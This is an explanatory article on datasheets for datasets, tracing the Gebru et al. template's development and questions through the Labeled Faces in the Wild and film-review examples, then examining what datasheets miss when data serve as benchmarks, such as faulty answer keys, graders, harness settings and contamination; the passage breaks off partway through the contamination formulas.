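# Datasheets for Datasets, and Their Use for Benchmarks and Simulated Test Environments

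## What is a datasheet for a dataset, and what was it meant to do?

A datasheet for a dataset is a document in which the makers of a collection of data answer a standard list of questions about it. They explain why they made it, what it contains, how they gathered and processed it, what others should and should not use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the practice in *Datasheets for Datasets* for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. The seven researchers, most of them then at Microsoft, took the name and the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of specifications.

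### Basic terms

A *dataset* is a stored collection of examples, such as two thousand film reviews saved in a folder. Each review is an *instance*. If someone has marked each review as favourable or unfavourable, that mark is the review's *label*. Developers usually divide a dataset into fixed parts. They might train a model on 1,600 of the reviews, adjust its settings using another 200 and test it on the last 200. This division is called a *split*, and it is meant to ensure that the test uses only reviews that played no part in training or adjusting the model.

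A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The 200 test reviews become a benchmark when researchers agree to rank models by the percentage of reviews they sort correctly. A *benchmark suite* is several benchmarks that researchers publish or score together.

Some tests have no stored answers and instead place a system in an *environment*, a program that responds to the system's actions with new observations. One example is a mock online shop where an AI assistant has to return a pair of shoes, and each click determines which page appears next. A *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. In the shop, it could be a short script that looks for the refund in the order records. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allows several graders on a single task in its engineering guidance of January 2026.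 It also describes a model that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user, so the choice of grader can decide the result. Gebru and colleagues wrote their questions with stored data in mind and conceded that the questions may cause problems for datasets that keep changing.

### The problem

Most developers train or test their models on datasets that other people made, sometimes for a different purpose. Gebru and colleagues observed that a model is unlikely to perform well when the conditions of its use differ from the data it was trained or tested on, and that machine learning had no standard process for documenting datasets.

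In a later draft, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) gave examples of harm from flawed data. Three commercial programs that classify gender from photographs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system that had amplified the gender biases of the tech industry. Gebru and colleagues thought accidental misuse was more likely when developers lack expertise in machine learning or in the field where they apply it, and new tools were giving such people easy access to datasets and models. These cases are evidence that flawed data do harm, but they don't show whether a datasheet would have prevented it, since a developer can have a full description and ignore it.

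*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) uses a hypothetical case to show how documentation might help. An American university builds a system that scans tweets to tell doctors which infectious diseases are active nearby, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The university adapts the system to take in tweets from Abuja, but the doctors there end up ordering unnecessary tests. The cause is a third-party component that identifies each tweet's language. It was trained only on edited American and British English, so it discards most of the Abuja tweets as "not English" at the first step. The hospital's staff could have noticed the mismatch before using the system if they had been given a description of the component's training data.

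Such descriptions were scarce. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two computational linguistics conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) ran an anonymous online survey for *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, and 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model.

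### The analogy with electronic components

An engineer who needs a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, can look up its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses in its datasheet. She needs this information because real capacitors depart from the textbook model in different ways, and whether a departure does harm depends on the circuit. Gebru and colleagues saw the same pattern in datasets, where a peculiarity that seems trivial in the data alone can have serious consequences for a system built on it.

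The analogy is much weaker for testing. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes standards for how manufacturers make and test components. A figure on a component's datasheet can therefore refer to a known procedure, which a sceptical buyer can repeat. Dataset makers have no comparable procedure for showing that a sample is representative. They may describe how they checked, but they chose the check themselves, and readers must either trust them or do their own check.

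Gebru and colleagues acknowledged part of this in their 2018 draft. They noted that component datasheets usually include a minimum set of tests, whereas two collections of face photographs intended for different settings need different specifications. They also pointed to market forces, noting that a hardware builder would never buy a component without a datasheet, while AI practitioners were training models on data whose limitations they did not understand. Dataset makers therefore lose few customers if they don't document their data.

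"Datasheets for Datasets" also draws a parallel with medicine. Before a drug trial starts, an institutional review board (a committee that vets research on people) and the US Food and Drug Administration must review the trial's design and the evidence that the drug is reasonably safe. In both medicine and electronics, someone other than the maker sets the tests or examines the evidence. The comparison arguably makes it clearer that the proposal for datasets gives nobody that job.

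### Two audiences, two aims

Datasheets are meant for both dataset creators and dataset consumers. For creators, the main aim is to encourage reflection. They should read the questions before collecting any data, answer them as they work, and change their plans if the answers give them reason to. For consumers, the aim is to provide enough information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid accidentally misusing it. Gebru and colleagues also hoped that policymakers, journalists and the people whose data a dataset contains would find datasheets useful, and that a researcher without access to a dataset could use its datasheet to build a similar one.

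These aims can conflict, because a creator who reflects honestly will find faults, and disclosing them to strangers carries risks. In the 2018 draft, Gebru and colleagues named legal exposure, bad publicity and the loss of proprietary information as hurdles for organisations. They also worried that some would hold back an imperfect datasheet until it was complete.

Some evidence suggests that writing documentation makes creators think about their datasets. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) worked with 12 teams at a large technology company on 22 documents similar to datasheets. In their case studies, creators found ways to improve their own datasets, for instance by considering why such a high percentage of values was unknown. However, the researchers who invented the format worked alongside the teams, and a team with only a template may not think as hard.

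In the 2018 draft, Gebru and colleagues had another aim that bears directly on benchmarks. They wanted a reader who knows how well a model performed on a dataset to understand what that performance means and when to be comfortable using the model. They therefore asked creators to recommend evaluation measures and to consider whether the data they ended up with served their original purpose. The published version leaves out the aim and both requests.

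### From draft to publication

Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over roughly two years. They wrote a first set from their own experience and tested it by writing datasheets for two widely used datasets, the face photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild and a collection of film reviews by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee. They chose these datasets largely because the original documentation was exemplary. Even so, they had to answer some questions about the film reviews as unknown, which suggests that an outsider can reconstruct little about a dataset with ordinary documentation.

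The exercise exposed gaps, redundancies and unclear wording. The authors revised the questions and gave them to product teams in two major US technology companies, where they helped some teams write datasheets and watched for questions that did not work. Meanwhile, they posted a draft online on 23 March 2018 and received comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners and policymakers. A team of lawyers also reviewed the questions. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published the final version in December 2021.

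The product teams' behaviour led to the largest changes. The 2018 draft ended with a section called "Legal & Ethical Considerations", which contained the questions on consent, privacy, harm and compliance with the law. Gebru and colleagues found that teams were more likely to answer such questions when they met them at the relevant stage of the work, so they deleted the section and spread its topics across the others. Consent, for example, now comes up under data collection. After hearing from the lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation with factual ones, such as how people were asked for consent, which an engineer can answer without making a legal judgment.

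The revised "Datasheets for Datasets" reworded other questions to discourage answers of just yes or no, and added a section on "Uses". In the 2018 draft, questions about other possible tasks were under motivation, among the creators' reasons for making the dataset. The separate section draws attention to how other people might use the data, including the tasks for which nobody should use it.

The trials were careful design work, but they were not an experiment. Gebru and colleagues do not report how many teams took part, how accurate their answers were, or whether any reader chose a different dataset because of a datasheet. The trials are good reason to trust the wording of the questions, but much weaker evidence that datasheets prevent misuse.

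### What a datasheet is not

Gebru and colleagues set out the limits of the proposal most fully in the January 2020 draft. They did not intend the questions as a checklist, and warned that datasheets are useful only if creators are transparent and forthcoming. They also did not want software to produce the answers, because automation would remove the chance to reflect. A datasheet is not a tool for tracking versions, although every updated version of a dataset should come with an updated datasheet. It does not prove what a dataset contains, or demonstrate construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

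Of these five points, only the one about automation remains explicit in the published article. Gebru and colleagues added a more general caution that datasheets cannot completely solve the problem of bias and harm, since creators cannot anticipate every use of their data. They also accepted that writing a datasheet will always take time, and that organisations would have to change their incentives to allow for it.

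For a benchmark, the caveat about construct validity is the most serious. Suppose a model sorts 95% of the film reviews correctly because it has picked up which directors critics tend to like. Even if the makers accurately described the number of reviews, their source and the split, the score would be poor evidence of how well the model recognizes opinion in a text. Gebru and colleagues thought a datasheet could contain enough information to highlight such a weakness. If the makers disclose that half the reviews concern a handful of directors, an alert reader will become suspicious. But the reader has to infer the weakness, because none of the published questions asks the makers directly whether their data measure what they claim.

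### Related proposals

Other researchers were designing similar documents at about the same time. Bender and Friedman's data statements cover only language data, but in more detail than datasheets do, with entries for the language variety, the speakers and the annotators. The dataset nutrition label of Holland and colleagues consists of separate modules, some of which software can compute from the data, and people other than the dataset's makers can produce one. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which Gebru co-wrote, applied the idea to trained models and called for test results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. Pushkarna and colleagues later designed data cards, structured summaries covering 31 aspects of a dataset, to complement the longer datasheet.

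Datasheets and model cards have each been cited more than 2,000 times, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). As recently as 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommended that no training dataset enter a registry without a seven-part datasheet.

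## What does the template ask?

The published template has fifty questions in seven groups, which roughly follow a dataset's life from the reasons for making it to its maintenance. Each group ends with room for other comments. Gebru and colleagues expect creators to adapt the questions to their own field and skip those that do not apply. They prefer an incomplete datasheet to none, so they expect creators to answer as many of the remaining questions as possible.

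| Group | Questions | When creators should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | No set time |
| Composition | 15 | After collecting the data, but they should read the questions beforehand |
| Collection process | 11 | After collecting the data, but they should read the questions beforehand |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | 3 | After processing the data, but they should read the questions beforehand |
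| Uses | 5 | No set time |
| Distribution | 6 | Before distributing the data |
| Maintenance | 7 | Before distributing the data |

The two datasheets that Gebru and colleagues wrote while testing the questions show what answers look like. One describes Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs released in 2007 for research on face recognition. It accompanies the 2018 draft and uses an early wording of the questions. The other describes a dataset of film reviews and is the only one included in the published appendix. Gebru and colleagues had not created either dataset, so they pieced the answers together from websites and papers.

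### Motivation

Creators explain why they made the dataset, including any particular task or gap they had in mind. They also name the team that made it, the organisation behind the team and its funders. The funding question is meant to reveal financial interests. For example, a hospital comparing medical scanners would want to know if a company that sells them had paid for a collection of scans.

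A stated purpose is useful only if it is narrow enough to rule out some uses. According to the datasheet by Gebru and colleagues, the makers of Labeled Faces built it for pair matching, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Some researchers have adapted the images to identification, a different task in which a program picks out which of many known people a photograph shows. A program that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a thousand looks excellent at pair matching, but if it compared a single photograph with those of 10,000 strangers, it would produce about ten false matches. A developer who read only that the dataset was for "face recognition" could easily miss the difference between the two tasks.

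### Composition

Composition is the largest group of questions. Creators describe what an instance represents, how many instances there are, what data each one contains, whether it has a label and whether any information is missing.

The definition of an instance determines what every later number means. In the datasheet for Labeled Faces, an instance is a pair of images, but the answer about size gives 13,233 single images of 5,749 people, so 13,233 is not the number of test items. Of those people, 1,680 have two or more images and 4,069 have only one. A matched pair needs two photographs of the same person, so about 71% of the people can appear only in mismatched pairs. A summary table in the datasheet mistakenly gives the number of people as 5,649, which does not match its own breakdown.

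Creators then state whether the dataset is complete or a sample and, if it is a sample, what larger set it comes from. If they consider the sample representative, they describe how they verified this, and if it is not, they explain why. In the 2018 draft, they had to say whether the sample was representative but not how they knew. For the film reviews, the published wording led to the answer "No tests were run to determine representativeness," so anyone who needs a representative sample knows they still have to check.

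Labeled Faces is a sample of people who appeared in online news. Its makers wanted a wide range of ages and ethnic groups, but news editors had in effect already chosen the people. Researchers at Michigan State University estimated in 2014 that 77.5% of the subjects were male, 83.5% were White and only 1.57% were aged 20 or under. These figures did not exist when the dataset came out. A developer of a system for schools could learn from them that a high overall score is almost no evidence of how well the system works on children.

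The 2018 list lacked the question "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" Creators only had to say whether there was an erratum, which covers mistakes already reported. Redundancies can matter as much as errors. The makers of Labeled Faces removed duplicate photographs but kept some extremely similar ones, such as pictures of a celebrity that different photographers took at almost the same moment. If two of these form a matched pair, a program could match them by the clothes and lighting and hardly need to recognize the face.

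Another question covers datasets that rely on outside resources, such as links to websites, tweets or other datasets. Their creators should say whether anyone guarantees that the linked material will stay available and unchanged, which licences or fees apply to it, and whether an archived copy of the whole dataset exists. Suppose a team publishes 50,000 tweet addresses with labels, and users delete a fifth of the tweets over the next three years. Two laboratories that download the collection three years apart will then test their programs on different data under the same name. An archived copy would let them use the same data. If there isn't one, they could at least see from the datasheet that they shouldn't compare their scores. Labeled Faces avoids this problem because the download includes all the images.

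The other questions in this group are about confidential material, offensive content and people. If the data relate to people, creators describe any subpopulations and their shares, and say whether someone could identify individuals and whether the data reveal sensitive matters such as health or religion. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading "relate to people" broadly, to include any text that people wrote. On that reading, exam questions or commented computer code would also qualify.

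### Splits

The composition section includes a question about data splits, which matters most when people use the data to compare programs. In the final version, creators describe any recommended training, development and test splits and explain "the rationale behind them". The request for a rationale was not in the 2018 version.

Readers can't tell from the sizes of the training and test splits what the division is meant to prevent. Labeled Faces is split by person, and its datasheet says that "none of the people in the training split are in the test split". The test is meant to use faces the program has never seen, but a program that trained on nine photographs of a politician might recognize the tenth from memory. If a later user knew only the sizes of the splits and shuffled the pairs at random, the same people could appear in both, and the score might rise even though the program was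 no better with unfamiliar faces.

The datasheet by Gebru and colleagues also sets out how to use the parts. View 1 is for development. It has 1,100 matched and 1,100 mismatched pairs for training and 500 of each for testing, and researchers may train and test on it as often as they like. View 2 is only for the final model and consists of ten subsets. Researchers train on nine subsets, test on the tenth and repeat the procedure until each subset has been the test set once. They then report the mean of the ten accuracies together with its standard error, which indicates how much the mean might vary by chance. If the accuracies are p₁ to p₁₀ and their mean is μ, the formulas are:

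σ = √(Σ(pᵢ − μ)² / 9)

standard error = σ / √10

For example, if five runs give 90% and five give 94%, the mean is 92%, the standard deviation is about 2.1 percentage points and the standard error is about 0.7. A rival program with a mean of 92.3% would therefore not be clearly better.

The makers chose two views over the usual three-way division because it leaves more data for both training and testing. However, some data appear in both views, which the datasheet lists as a possible source of "very small biases". Knowing both the reason and the drawback, a researcher can judge whether the arrangement suits a new purpose.

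Training also follows one of two sets of rules. Under the restricted rules, researchers may know only whether each given pair matches. Under the unrestricted rules, they may also use people's names to form additional pairs, so ten photographs of one person yield 45 matched pairs. Researchers must report which rules they followed, since otherwise readers might credit an algorithm with an improvement that came from more training data. Even so, the maintainers later had to clarify the rules because it had become unclear how the published methods compared.

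The answer for the film reviews is much less detailed. Each review carries a tag that lets researchers repeat the original experiments, and the measure is accuracy. The answer gives no rationale, and readers cannot tell whether one critic's reviews may appear in both training and testing. The collection includes up to forty reviews per critic, so a program might learn to recognize a generous critic's style.

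### Collection process

For the collection process, creators explain how they acquired the data. It may be observed directly, such as raw text, reported by people about themselves, or inferred from other data, such as ages guessed by a model. A user who mistook guessed ages for recorded ones could train a new model to repeat the old model's mistakes. For reported and inferred data, creators also explain whether and how they verified it.

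The method of collection can reveal limits that counts don't show. Labeled Faces contains only faces that a program called the Viola-Jones face detector found in news photographs. The detector mostly finds faces seen from the front, so the dataset has few faces seen from the side, above or below. Someone who wants to recognize people in footage from a ceiling camera should therefore expect worse results than the published scores. The names came from the photographs' captions, so a wrong caption could produce a wrong label.

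Creators also state when they collected the data and whether the material was created in the same period. If a team downloads old news articles in 2020 and the datasheet gives only the download date, a developer may assume that the articles reflect current language and events.

Other questions cover who did the work, such as students, crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online for pay) or contractors, and how much they earned. Pay is partly a matter of fairness, but it arguably affects quality too, because people who earn a few cents per label have a reason to hurry. Even for their two well-documented examples, Gebru and colleagues could not find out who had collected the data, what those people earned or when they did the work. The January 2020 draft also included a question about the resource cost of collecting the data, but the authors later removed it.

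When the data relate to people, creators say whether they obtained the data directly or through a third party, whether they notified the people, and whether those people consented. Under the template's final wording, creators should also reproduce the exact language of the notice and the consent, and describe any way for people to withdraw consent. For example, if a company wants to use voice recordings in a product, the consent form might show that the speakers agreed only to university research, which the statement "All participants gave informed consent" would not reveal. Creators also report any ethical review and any analysis of the dataset's potential effects on the people in it.

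For Labeled Faces, the answer to the question about notification is no. The makers took the photographs from public websites without telling the people in them. Two related answers are weaker. Gebru and colleagues wrote that there was "minimal risk for harm" because the data were already public, but a labelled collection of faces is much easier to exploit than a photograph in an old news story. They also concluded that the dataset did not comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation because the people had not consented. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data under that regulation, so its absence does not by itself show non-compliance. The lawyers' advice to replace such questions with factual ones therefore looks sound.

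### Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling

This group has three questions. Creators describe how they processed the data, and say whether they kept the raw version and whether others can obtain the software they used. This is meant to help users judge whether the processing suits their task. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text in "bag-of-words" form, which records the words that occur but not their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become identical, so the data are useless for tasks that depend on word order.

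The film reviews show how much can depend on labeling. Pang and Lee used only two labels, positive and negative, which they based on the critics' star ratings. On a five-star scale, four stars or more counted as positive and two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, three or more counted as positive and one or fewer as negative. They discarded everything in between. A program trained on this collection gets no lukewarm reviews to learn from, so an online shop that applied it to three-star reviews would be using it on a kind of text that Pang and Lee deliberately removed.

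The labeling also caused an error. The makers extracted ratings by searching for phrases such as "four out of five stars", and then deleted those phrases from the text. Some reviews gave the rating in several places, and the first filters missed some of these mentions. A program could therefore have found the answer in the text without judging the reviewer's opinion. A later version of the dataset corrected this.

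One answer in the same datasheet is vague: "Some additional unspecified automatic filtering was done." A reader can't tell what was removed, how much, or whether its absence matters. The raw data are available, but the software is not. The corresponding answer for Labeled Faces gives the face detector, its software version and its settings. It also records that a person removed false detections by hand, and that the makers enlarged each detected region by a factor of 2.2 before resizing it to 250 by 250 pixels. Even without a script, another team could come close to repeating the procedure, and could work out that hair and background remain in the pictures, where a program might use them as clues.

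The template has no question about tampering, such as an attacker planting false examples in training data. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes adding a security section to datasheets and model cards.

### Uses

Creators list the tasks people have already used the dataset for, link to any repository of papers or systems that use it, and suggest other possible tasks. They then describe anything about its composition or processing that could affect future uses, for example by leading to unfair treatment of groups, legal risks or financial harm, and what users could do about it. The last question is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

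The 2018 list did not include a question about unsuitable uses, so readers of the datasheet for Labeled Faces have to work them out from a list of limitations. These include that "the majority of the dataset consists of White males" and that there are few young people, side views, or images with very dark or otherwise extreme lighting. An informed reader could conclude that the images are a poor basis for a night-time security camera or for a claim that a program works equally well on women and men, but a less experienced reader may not.

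In their datasheet for the film reviews, Gebru and colleagues explain that all the data come from one domain, so a program trained on them may fail on other kinds of text. For that reason, they explicitly advise against using such programs "to make consequential decisions about people" without additional verification. An employer considering running one on job applicants' letters would find both a warning and a reason for it. The advice could be more specific about what verification would be enough, but it is far better than "use the data responsibly", which doesn't rule out any particular use.

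A repository of past uses helps only while someone maintains it. The repository for the film reviews stops in April 2012, so later problems with the data would not appear there.

### Distribution

Creators state whether, when and how they will share the dataset outside their organisation, and whether it has a digital object identifier, a reference that stays the same if the web address changes. The film reviews were on Bo Pang's page at Cornell University and had no such identifier or second archive, so old links depended on that page.

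The other three questions separate rights that users often confuse. The first is about the dataset's own licence or terms of use, including fees, the second is about restrictions third parties have imposed on its contents, and the last is about export controls and other regulations. A creator can license her own labels and arrangement of the data, but not a photograph that belongs to a newspaper.

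The licensing answers in the Labeled Faces datasheet can mislead. One answer states that the newspapers hold the copyright, that there is no licence, and that the makers only request a citation. The next states that there are "no fees or restrictions". A company that read only the second answer could conclude that it was free to sell a product containing the photographs, although the absence of a licence does not amount to permission from the newspapers. Similarly, the reviewers hold the copyright to the film reviews, yet the answer to the question about third-party restrictions is "No". For a new dataset, a helpful answer might show a company whose permission it needs by stating that the labels are free for any use, that the photographs remain under the terms of three named publishers, and that two of the three forbid commercial use.

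Export controls are government rules about sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They may apply to an entire dataset or to individual instances. For example, a collection of mostly harmless engineering drawings could include a few that a researcher may not legally send to a colleague in another country. The 2018 draft combined fees, access and export in one question, which made it easy to answer only the part about fees. The later version has a separate question about export controls, and the answer for the film reviews is at least an honest "Unknown".

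### Maintenance

Before releasing a dataset, its creators should decide who will host and support it and how users can reach that person. They should also say whether an erratum exists, whether and how often they will correct or extend the dataset, and how users will hear about changes. If they promised to delete people's data after a certain time, they should explain how they will enforce that limit. Such a promise is hard to keep once others have copied the data, so users need to know about it before they download the dataset.

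The final version has separate questions about who hosts the dataset and how to contact them, because a datasheet may answer only the first. The datasheet for the film reviews names Bo Pang as the maintainer and refers people who want to contribute to the original authors, but its answer on how to contact the maintainer is "Unknown". The one for Labeled Faces gives a name, an email address and a mailing list for announcements. Users who find errors need these contact details, as does someone who discovers her own photograph in the collection.

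Correcting a dataset after people have started comparing scores can make the comparison unfair. The home page of *Labeled Faces in the Wild* lists six matched pairs in View 2 that have wrong labels. The maintainers left the errors in place and told users not to correct them either, because doing so would give new results a slight, unfair advantage over those already published. But this means that a program that judged every pair correctly would fall short of a perfect score, because those six answers would be marked wrong.

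Pang and Lee released corrected versions of their review collection and kept the older ones available. The collection also grew from 1,400 reviews to 2,000. In the 2018 draft, Gebru and colleagues reproduced results for naive Bayes, a simple statistical classification method, before and after one repair of the data. The accuracies changed by at most half a percentage point, in one case from 81.0% to 81.5%, but some competing methods in the same table differ by only 0.2 points. A researcher who compared one method's score on the repaired data with another's on the original could therefore choose the less accurate method.

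The 2018 template asked creators only how they would announce that a dataset was obsolete. The final template also asks whether older versions will remain available, which helps users who want to repeat an old experiment plan accordingly. The last question asks whether others may extend the dataset, who checks their contributions and how users learn of them. The 2018 template also asked for a summary of the first experiments on the dataset, which is why the 2018 datasheet for the film reviews has tables of results. The final template omits that request.

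### Grading the answers

Most of the useful answers above contain something a reader can check or act on, such as a date, a software version or a named restriction. Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris (2025), in *AI Data Development*, tried to score answers on this quality. Dataset owners fill in a form, and each answer receives a value between −1 and 1. A known collection period or an exact number of instances scores 1, a vague period or an approximate number scores 0, and an unknown period or number scores −1. The average for each area is rated red below 0.39, yellow up to 0.79 and green above that.

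The scheme works well for facts like dates and counts, but less well for consent. Under the rules of Bahiru and colleagues, a dataset loses a full point if the people in it did not consent, even if the owners clearly disclose this. The score for the collection process is the average of eleven criteria, three of which are notification, consent and a way to withdraw it. If the makers of a collection of web photographs documented everything perfectly but answered no to all three, they would get eight scores of 1 and three of −1, an average of 0.45, which is yellow. The score thus mixes the quality of the documentation with the quality of the conduct it describes. Both are worth measuring, but combining them gives owners a reason to be less frank about consent, and the template of Gebru and colleagues depends on owners being frank.

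### Data that keep changing

The template assumes that a dataset stays the same long enough for someone to describe it. Gebru and colleagues conceded that the questions "may pose problems for dynamic datasets". For datasets that change infrequently, they advise updating the datasheet with each new version, but they offer no procedure for data that change often. The January 2020 draft had a longer caution that mentioned data arriving at a rate of instances per second.

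The difficulty affects some of the fifty questions more than others. If a collection of social media posts takes in a thousand new posts an hour, the size given in the datasheet will be wrong by 24,000 after a day, and answers about errors, subpopulations and the period of collection will also go out of date. The purpose, funder and contact address may stay correct for years. The datasheet's writers can freeze a dated copy for testing and describe that copy. They can also describe the rule by which posts enter and leave the collection, since the rule may stay the same while the contents change. Describing the rule also suits a simulated environment better, because its observations do not exist until a program acts in it.

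## What does the template leave out when the data serve as a test?

Even a dataset that never changes can be hard to interpret once people use it as a benchmark. Someone who reads that a model scored 78% wants to know what ability the number represents, how the grader reached it and whether the model had seen the questions before. The template's fifty questions address these matters only indirectly. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) proposed a separate form for evaluations in *Eval Factsheets*, noting that datasheets document where data came from and what they contain, but not the evaluation method.

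| What a reader of a score needs | Closest questions in the template | What the answers can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The ability and the evidence for it | Purpose and intended task | A definition, and evidence that the questions require the ability |
| The accuracy of the answer key | Known errors, labeling, erratum | How many answers are wrong |
| The scoring rule | None | Which responses count as correct |
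| The prompt and other settings | None | Worked examples, tools, limits and number of attempts |
| Human and chance baselines | Contents of an instance | How well people do |
| Contamination checks | Sources, dates and distribution | Whether anyone looked for leaks |
| Hidden test questions | Splits and distribution | Who holds them and how often developers may submit |
| The point at which the test stops separating models | Updates | When to retire the benchmark |

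### The ability and the evidence for it

Creators have to state a purpose, but "to test reasoning" would be an acceptable answer, even though it doesn't define reasoning or explain why a model that can't reason would fail the questions.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark makers supply this information in their papers. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new benchmarks of large language models, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that qualified. The makers defined what they wanted to measure in 78.2% of the papers, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned concepts without an agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, under a fairly lenient standard that counted suggestions that a design better captured what users want. 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical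 tests to compare results.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. But the reviewers would have to have misjudged many papers to account for a gap of nearly half.

Sometimes an ordinary datasheet would help a knowledgeable reader see what a benchmark doesn't measure. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from it can't predict how a model handles larger numbers. A reader who knew the exam could work this out if the datasheet named it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) classifies more than 95% of the questions in each of four cybersecurity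 benchmarks as tests of knowledge rather than analysis. The benchmarks' makers would have disclosed this if they had broken down their instances by type.

Other problems appear only in the results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of bias should rank models more similarly than a test of bias and a test of reasoning. But the accuracy score on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. Even if a datasheet described every such question accurately, the reader would still take the score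 for a measure of bias.

Desai and colleagues caution that a weak correlation may also mean that a concept such as bias has several parts. They encourage makers to document the scope of what they intend to measure. Hanna Wallach, one of Desai's co-authors, also co-wrote "Datasheets for Datasets".

### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose 6% of the answers in the key to a 1,000-question test are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly will score 94%, because the grader will mark 60 of its answers as mistakes. A reader who doesn't know about the errors will think the system still has something to learn. A score of 97% would be even more misleading, because a system can score above 94% only by giving wrong answers that match the key. That suggests it has memorised the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

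The 6% is realistic. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, including unclear wording as well as wrong answer keys. In the virology sample, 57% of the questions had errors. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 57% on the virology questions, and 93% on those without errors. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues considered possible evidence of memorisation.

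Benchmark makers who fill in the template would report any errors they already know of and explain how they produced the answer key. Full answers to these questions would have helped with MMLU, whose errors Gema and colleagues found hard to trace because its makers had documented the annotation so poorly. However, makers who have never rechecked their answer key can honestly report no known errors. A more useful question would be what share of the answers someone independently rechecked, and how many of those were wrong.

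Careful checking before release may not be enough either. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and automated tests decide whether a model has fixed each one. Before releasing it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review every candidate problem, and a datasheet written that year could have described a careful procedure. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious faults. One problem's tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark even if all the unaudited ones are sound.

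### Scoring rules, settings and baselines

A benchmark with sound questions and a correct key can still produce wrong scores. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, give an example from the physics benchmark PHYBench. In one problem, the task is to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The answer in the key is √6P/18, and the model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grader compared the form of the expressions and gave the model zero. After Ansari and colleagues changed the grader and removed 13 flawed questions out of 100, the model's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

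The corrected figure may be slightly too high, because the physicists audited only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. Any wrong answer keys that the model happened to match stayed in the test. But most of the faults the physicists found on PHYBench were in the grading, and a complete datasheet would have contained no sign of them.

Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a benchmark and sets its prompts, tools and limits. Desai and colleagues gave models no worked examples before each question, whereas an earlier study called HELM had given them a few. On ten benchmarks, the two studies ranked models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where a model writes its answer freely and the answer must match a label exactly, the correlation was only 0.25. These numbers are crude because the studies had only three models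 in common. Both studies used the same stored questions, so any datasheet for those questions would also be the same.

Benchmark creators can't know which settings later users will choose, but they can recommend some. The creators of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have preferred them to build the calculation into the scoring, so that a difference in tools could not be mistaken for a difference in reasoning.

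Readers also need something to compare a score with. On yes/no questions, a model that guesses gets about 50%, and on questions with four options it gets about 25%. If s is the score and c is the chance level, the share of the possible improvement over guessing is:

(s − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 60% is 20% of the way from guessing to perfection on a test with two options per question, and 47% of the way on a test with four. A datasheet that describes the instances properly will include the number of options, so the reader can do this calculation. Human performance can't be calculated this way, so someone has to give people the test and report who they were, how long they had and what they could look up. Only 32.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed include a comparison with people.

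### Questions the model has already seen

*Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Suppose a model's true ability on a benchmark is 60%, but it has memorised the answers to a random 10% of the questions. It gets all of those right and 60% of the others, so its score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60, or 64%. If m is the share it has memorised and a is its true ability, then:

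score = m + (1 − m)a

inflation = m(1 − a)

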